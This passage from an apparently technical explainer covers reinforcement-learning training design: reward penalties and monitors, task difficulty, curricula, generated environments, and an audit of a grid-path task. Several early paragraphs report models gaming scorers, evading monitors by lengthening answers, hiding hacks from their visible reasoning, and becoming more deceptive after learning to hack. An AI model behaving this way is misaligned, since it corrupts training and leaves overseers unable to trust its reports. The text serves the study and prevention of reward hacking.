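The size of the penalty mattered as well. It was equal to the 3 points for a correct program, so a flagged hack was left with the 0.5 points for correct format, the same as most wrong answers. When a monitor missed 10% of hacks, the average hack earned

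$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8$$

That was more than the reward for a wrong answer, and hacking increased sharply in one of three runs. The $\lambda$ defined earlier was zero, because the penalty only removed the hack's undeserved reward. Subtracting another 0.33 points would have brought the average down to 0.5.

A monitor's accuracy alone was a poor predictor of how well it worked. A probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal vectors, was right only 80% of the time during training, yet combining it with a penalty kept hacking at zero in all three runs. An artificial monitor that was right 90% of the time allowed the failure just described. With three runs each, some of this difference could be due to chance.

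Models may also learn to get past the monitor. In the runs where hacking became dominant, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 points from start to finish. In one of these runs, the model's answers grew much longer than usual, and the judge was less accurate on long ones. METR recommends using a monitor to find flaws in the scorer and then repairing the scorer, which avoids training the model against the monitor. This is slower and requires someone to understand each hack.

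Another approach is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that it may exploit the scorer, and remove that instruction afterward. In the comparison, it gave only partial protection, and results varied widely between runs. It may be more useful for keeping learned hacking from affecting other behaviour. Anthropic found that models that learned to hack also became more deceptive in other situations, and Rogero reports that this kind of prompt reduced that effect.

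If a perfect verifier is expensive, developers can use it on only some training steps. Egashira and colleagues overcame the stall caused by rewarding "Certainly" by using an accurate verifier on every tenth step. To prevent the "python" collapse, they had to use it on every second step. In most cases the model kept using the rewarded word but also did the arithmetic correctly.

### When the method should count

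Whether to reward a correct answer reached by strange steps depends on what the answer is for. If someone wants the factors of a large number, multiplying them together is enough to check the answer, and it doesn't matter whether the model found them by theory or by trying candidates. The same is true of a Lean proof of a correctly stated theorem. Rewarding only human-like methods in such cases would reject valid work because it is unfamiliar, and would have discouraged AlphaGo's move 37. It would also make legitimate attempts succeed less often, which would increase the relative advantage of any remaining shortcut.

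How a model solves a problem matters more when the checked cases represent others that nobody will check. A few tests may represent every input a program will receive, and ten labelled trains may represent the next thousand. Even then, the aim is usually a solution that works on new cases, which an unfamiliar rule might do but a memorised list of labels would not. It is better to test for this directly, with new cases or new names, than to ask whether a person would have solved the problem the same way.

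People sometimes need to follow a model's steps. A tutor who gets the right answer by a method the student has never seen isn't much help, and a doctor can't easily check a diagnosis without usable reasons. In these cases developers can reward clarity, preferably by testing whether a reader can use the explanation. Rewarding an explanation for looking sensible is riskier. In Google's small training run, letting the reasoning text influence the reward was followed by a sharp rise in hacks that did not appear in the reasoning. A developer who wants to use a model's reasoning to catch cheating therefore has a good reason to leave it out of the reward, even if the reasoning ends up less tidy than a person's.

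## Choosing training tasks

A model learns nothing from a task if every attempt earns the same reward, even when the verifier is perfect. Developers using GRPO therefore need tasks that the model solves on only some attempts. They also need tasks on which the strategy they want succeeds more often than any other.

### Tasks that are too easy or too hard

If a model solves a task with probability $q$, a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure has variance $q(1-q)$. The selection rule gives the same expression for the push toward success if we treat success and failure as two strategies. This expression is zero when the model always or never succeeds, and largest when it succeeds half the time.

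In a group of $G$ attempts, the chance of mixed results is

$$1 - q^G - (1-q)^G$$

| Success rate | Variance | Groups of 8 with mixed results | Groups of 64 with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0099 | 7.7% | 47% |
| 10% | 0.09 | 57% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 99.2% | Practically all |

Success rates of 99% and 90% give the same figures as 1% and 10%.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare results more weight. If four of eight attempts pass, each passing attempt gets an advantage of +1, but if only one passes, it gets +2.65. The extra weight helps when the model has found a good method, but a lucky guess gets just as much.

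A task can also look impossible only because the sample was small, as some problems probably did in the overtraining study. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) found that the set of supposedly unlearnable tasks depends heavily on how researchers select it. Performance on those tasks did improve during training, about a third as fast as on the others.

### Human ratings and the model's own success rate

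Many competition problems come with records of how many people solved them, which would be convenient for choosing training tasks. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) examined whether models represent how difficult a problem is for people. For each of 60 models, they trained probes to predict a problem's difficulty from the model's internal vectors just before it starts to answer.

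For problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), the difficulty ratings came from students' results, and the best probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with them. For a set of school mathematics problems, the ratings came from the results of other language models, and the best correlation was 0.58.

Lugoloobi and Russell then trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a version of GRPO and fitted new probes after every step. The probes for human ratings stayed about as accurate or improved, while those for model-derived ratings lost up to half their accuracy in the early and middle layers. After removing the general trend over training, they found that versions of the model with more accurate probes for human ratings scored higher on MATH-500, while versions with more accurate probes for model-derived ratings scored slightly lower.

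Human ratings may provide a stable signal that reinforcement learning strengthens. However, the human and model-derived ratings covered different problems, which could explain some of the contrast. The model-derived ratings also described how other models had done, and the main training result comes from one run of one small model.

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, used both kinds of rating on the same AMC problems. Human difficulty was again easier to predict from the internal vectors, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, compared with 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's own success rate. But the probes trained on GPT-OSS-20B's own results predicted its failures better than the human ratings did. As the model's reasoning effort rose from low to high, the correlation between its predicted difficulty and the human ratings fell from about 0.65 to 0.45.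 Some of this decline may be noise, because each success rate was estimated from only five attempts.

Neither study chose or ordered training tasks by human ratings, so neither shows that doing so would improve training. A model can represent how hard a problem is for people even if the problem is not equally hard for the model. For example, a problem that only 5% of students solve is nearly useless for GRPO if the model solves it 99% of the time.

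Measuring a model's success rate with eight attempts at each of 100,000 tasks takes 800,000 attempts, and the results go out of date as the model improves. A developer could use human ratings to decide which tasks to sample first, then choose among those by the model's own success rate. Inamdar, Anderson and Tang (2026), in *Level Up*, instead rated problems using a series of increasingly capable models. They kept the problems that got steadily easier as the models got more capable, and found that training on them from easiest to hardest worked best.

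### Whether to start with easy tasks

People usually learn arithmetic before algebra, but a model may not need its tasks in order of difficulty. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) compared training on logic tasks from easy to hard with the reverse, and each order gave better results on the tasks that came last. Mixing all the tasks from the start gave better results overall than either order.

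Models trained on a mix of easy and hard problems can learn the easy ones first, even when the problems aren't presented in that order. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) describes models that were trained to multiply numbers of different lengths and learned the shorter ones first, which then helped them with longer ones. When the training set had large gaps between lengths, the models went long periods without improving on the longer numbers, and sometimes never improved.

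A schedule that adjusts to the model's performance may do better than either a fixed order or a mixture. *REASONING GYM* (2025) started a small model on three-letter words and increased the length whenever its performance passed 70% over 20 training steps. The model learned faster than one trained on all lengths at once and finished with better results, even on the longest words. The experiment covered only one word task, so the result may not hold for tasks that are harder to arrange by difficulty.

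### Medium tasks and tasks the model almost always fails

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, from May 2026, compared training on easy, medium and hard problems with the same sampling budget. The researchers sorted the problems by the results of eight attempts before training, then compared the models' average scores on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training problems | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct |
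|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 30.9 | 36.1 | 21.3 |
| Easy: all eight attempts passed | 33.6 | 43.0 | 20.8 |
| Medium: some attempts passed | 38.1 | 47.6 | 21.3 |
| Hard: no attempts passed | 31.9 | 35.4 | 19.7 |
| All problems | 37.6 | 46.7 | 20.8 |

Training on medium problems gave the best result of any training set for all three models, but the advantage over training on all problems was less than one point. For the smallest model, that advantage depended on one more correct answer on the 30 AIME problems. The study also reports two different average scores for that model after training on all problems, 37.6 and 36.7, and the gap between them is larger than the advantage. For the DeepSeek model, even training on medium problems was no better than not training at all. The evidence that hard problems give poor results is stronger, at least for the two Qwen models.

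Some of the harm came from lucky answers. When the researchers trained the smallest model on a single geometry problem that it almost never solved, it learned to write the answer, 40, without any reasoning. Its average response on other problems shrank from 511 tokens to 46, and its MATH-500 score fell from 65.0% to 48.4%. Training on one problem exaggerates the effect, but the same kind of update can occur in a larger run.

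Other problems were hard because the official answer was wrong. In one, Henry takes nine pills a day for 14 days, and the task is to find the total cost. The model correctly answered $574, but the answer key listed $41, the cost for one day. Suppose 5% of a set's official answers are wrong and the model never matches them, and that it can't solve 10% of the remaining problems. Then about a third of the problems it never gets marked correct on have a wrong official answer.

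Tasks that the model almost always fails may also be useful for training, because they leave the most room for improvement. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum* cites experiments in which models improved most on tasks just beyond what they could already do. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, a blog post from July 2026, describes the ideal task as one that the model would probably fail in a single attempt but solve at least once in 64 attempts.

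These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the usefulness of a rarely solved task depends partly on how many attempts the developer can run. A model that solves a task once in 64 attempts on average would produce mixed results in only 12% of groups of eight, but in 63% of groups of 64. In the May study, the Qwen models also did better when the medium set included problems solved only once in eight attempts than when it was limited to those solved within two or four. The broader set also contained more problems, so greater variety may have contributed.

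Training on tasks that the model almost always fails may also encourage cheating. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* cites research by Anthropic in which repeated failure activated an internal pattern resembling desperation that made cheating more likely. The post speculates that if this pattern is also active during the rare honest successes, reinforcement could strengthen it even when the verifier never rewards a cheat. It also cites an experiment in which a model learned to cheat from training examples even though researchers had removed all the cheating solutions.

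One critic went further in August 2026, arguing that developers should avoid such tasks and use ones that a model solves in about four attempts. The previous section's calculation for shortcuts partly supports this, without any appeal to desperation. A shortcut that passes 5% of the time is rewarded more often than honest work that succeeds 1.5% of the time, but less often than honest work that succeeds 25% of the time. However, a shortcut that always passes is rewarded more often than either, so easier tasks can't replace a sound verifier. Nobody seems to have tested the proposal directly by training copies of one model on easier and harder tasks with the same loopholes and comparing how often they cheat.

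Faulty tasks make the problem worse because a model can sometimes pass them only by cheating. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* reports that Epoch AI found errors in about a third of the official solutions to FrontierMath, a carefully reviewed set of hard problems. OpenAI found that 18.8% of the tasks it audited in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, tested for features that the instructions didn't mention. The post also points out that if every impossible training task is short, a model may learn to admit defeat only on short tasks. Developers could include some tasks that a model can recognize as impossible only after a lot of work.

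### Helping a model reach its first success

Dropping every task that a model can't solve would limit what it can learn. Developers can instead change the task or give the model temporary help until some of its attempts succeed.

One method is to reverse the problem. For example, "Tim buys 3 dozen eggs at $0.50 each; how much did he pay?" becomes a question that gives the $18 total and asks how many dozen he bought. The May study reversed its hard problems. After training on them, the smallest model averaged 36.9 on the benchmarks, compared with 31.9 after training on the original hard problems, but this was no better than training on the whole set.

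Another approach is to show the model part of a solution. *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 4,428 olympiad problems, with and without the first 80% of a human solution. Given 64 attempts per problem, the model solved 70.8% with the partial solution and 68.6% without it. It solved 5.9% of the problems only with the partial solution and 3.6% only without it. Some of both must be due to chance, so the partial solution made a difference on fewer problems than the 5.9% suggests.

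Wu and colleagues used the successful attempts to prepare the model for reinforcement learning. They selected problems that the model had originally solved less than 25% of the time and fine-tuned it on its own correct solutions to them, including those it had written with hints. They then ran reinforcement learning without hints, using a variant of GRPO that skips groups in which every attempt gets the same result.

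| Preparation before reinforcement learning | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1% | 60.5% | 39.8% |
| Solutions written without hints | 68.3% | 60.8% | 38.3% |
| Solutions written with and without hints | 70.0% | 61.6% | 40.3% |

The guided solutions helped slightly on all three tests. Making 64 attempts per problem instead of 16 added 3.7 to 6.2 points for the model with no preparation. The runs with 64 attempts used a quarter as many problems, so the total number of attempts in each training step was the same.

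Fine-tuning directly on the human solutions worked much worse, although such solutions can be good hints. They are often short and leave out steps that an expert reader can fill in but the model may need to write down.

Developers can also put worked examples of other problems in the prompt and gradually remove them. In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) added two examples to half of the prompts at the start of training and steadily reduced that share to zero. They compared this method with ordinary GRPO on five kinds of puzzle, using two 3-billion-parameter models. In tests without examples, the models trained with this method had higher success rates in all ten comparisons, by 1.3 to 22.3 percentage points.

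The method was especially helpful with Q, a programming language that is rare in pretraining text. After training with it, a model that already had some training in Q solved 26.3% of the test problems, compared with 5.0% after ordinary GRPO. Ordinary GRPO produced more programs with valid syntax, but they passed fewer tests.

The examples can also teach a particular strategy. Those for word sorting showed how to compare the numerical codes of letters, and after training, the model used this method without being shown an example. This helps when the strategy is good, but a poor one can hold the model back. With RLOO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, the examples raised the success rate on word sorting from 20% to 67%, but lowered it on one-dimensional ARC puzzles from 10% to 8% and on matrix operations from 9% to 2%. The model also did worse on the ARC puzzles when training started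 with examples in every prompt than when it used none.

### Generated tasks

Writing thousands of varied tasks by hand is slow, so developers increasingly have language models write programs that generate them. *RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) started with about 100 topics, such as sorting and graph coloring. For each topic, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote eight environments, meaning programs that each create problems at five levels of difficulty, state them in words and check the answers.

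A language model judge checked the code and then the questions for missing information and ways to avoid the intended reasoning. Environments that failed this review got one revision. Claude then attempted the remaining problems, and the researchers kept an environment only if Claude succeeded less often as the difficulty rose. This left 418 environments.

That last check can also expose some shortcuts. If Claude finds a trick that works at every level, its success rate stays flat and the environment fails the check. The check would miss a trick that works only on small problems, because success would still fall as the problems grow.

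After reinforcement learning on about 16,000 of these problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 65.9% to 75.2% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, and from 82.3% to 91.4% on school mathematics. On a harder version of the reasoning benchmark it rose from 11.2% to 14.3%, but always giving each task's most common answer would score 13.1%.

Training on more environments seemed to help. With the total number of problems held at about 16,000, a model trained on 400 environments scored 75.2% on BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 69.9% for 100 environments and 71.2% for 25. Checking answers with code also mattered, since the trained model reached only 68.8% when Claude instead wrote the reference answers by reasoning in words.

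### Auditing one task

A judge that reads a task may miss a cheap strategy that training would find. Developers can look for such strategies by listing everything that might pass and estimating how often each would succeed. One of He and colleagues' environments gives the model a grid of numbers:

```
2 7 3 1
5 1 8 4
3 6 2 9
1 4 7 2
```

The model has to get from the top left to the bottom right, moving only right or down, and give the smallest possible total of the numbers along the way. The intended strategy is dynamic programming, which means working out the cheapest way to reach each cell from the results for the cells above it and to its left:

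```
 2  9 12 13
 7  8 16 17
10 14 16 25
11 15 22 24
```

The answer is 24. The verifier checks only this number, so at least three other strategies could pass.

- The model could add up all 20 possible routes.
- It could always move to the smaller neighboring number. On this grid that gives 25, but on many others it gives the right answer.
- It could guess a plausible total.

The figures below, except the route count, are invented to show how the audit works. They assume that dynamic programming takes 15 tokens per cell and gets each cell right 99.5% of the time, and that listing routes takes three tokens per number. A developer would replace them with measurements from the untrained model. The last column uses the selection rule, $p_i(r_i - \bar r)$.

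| Strategy | Share of attempts | Tokens | Success rate | Push from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic programming | 10% | 240 | 92% | +0.03 |
| Listing every route | 40% | 420 | 90% | +0.12 |
| Moving to the smaller number | 30% | 60 | 45% | −0.05 |
| Guessing | 20% | 5 | 8% | −0.10 |

Training would strengthen listing about four times as much as dynamic programming, because listing starts out more common and the two succeed almost equally often. A person might also look over a few promising routes on such a small grid, so the model's approach wouldn't be especially strange.

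Three changes would favor dynamic programming. First, the grid could have seven rows and seven columns, which would give 924 routes. Listing them would take about 36,000 tokens, far beyond a limit of 8,192. Second, the task could require the route as well as the total, which makes a random guess almost certain to fail. The verifier should accept any route with the lowest total, since there may be several. Third, the program that creates the grids could discard those where always moving to the smaller number gives a route with the lowest total.

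| Strategy | Tokens | Success rate | Push from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic programming | 735 | 78% | +0.07 |
| Listing every route | 36,000 | 0% | −0.03 |
| Moving to the smaller number | 120 | 0% | −0.02 |
| Guessing | 40 | About 0% | −0.02 |

The overall success rate falls from 60% to about 8%, but nearly every success now comes from the intended strategy. About 48% of groups of eight attempts would still contain both successes and failures. If the model used dynamic programming in only 1% of attempts, 6% of groups would be mixed, and the early prompts would probably need a few worked examples. Pang and Wang's single-solution digit problems discouraged guessing in a similar way.

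The verifier also needs to be tested. Suppose its code checks the row number instead of the column number and so ignores every route that begins by moving right. It would still give 24 for the grid above, where the best route begins by moving down, but it would reject the correct answer on up to half of all grids. Comparing its answers with those found by listing every route on a few hundred small grids would reveal the mistake.

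Developers should repeat the audit if the model gets new tools. A short program can try all 924 routes almost instantly, so listing them becomes practical again. A grid with 20 rows and columns has about 35 billion routes, so dynamic programming is the better choice even in code. Reading some of the successful attempts after a short period of training also helps, because a model may find a strategy that nobody thought to list.
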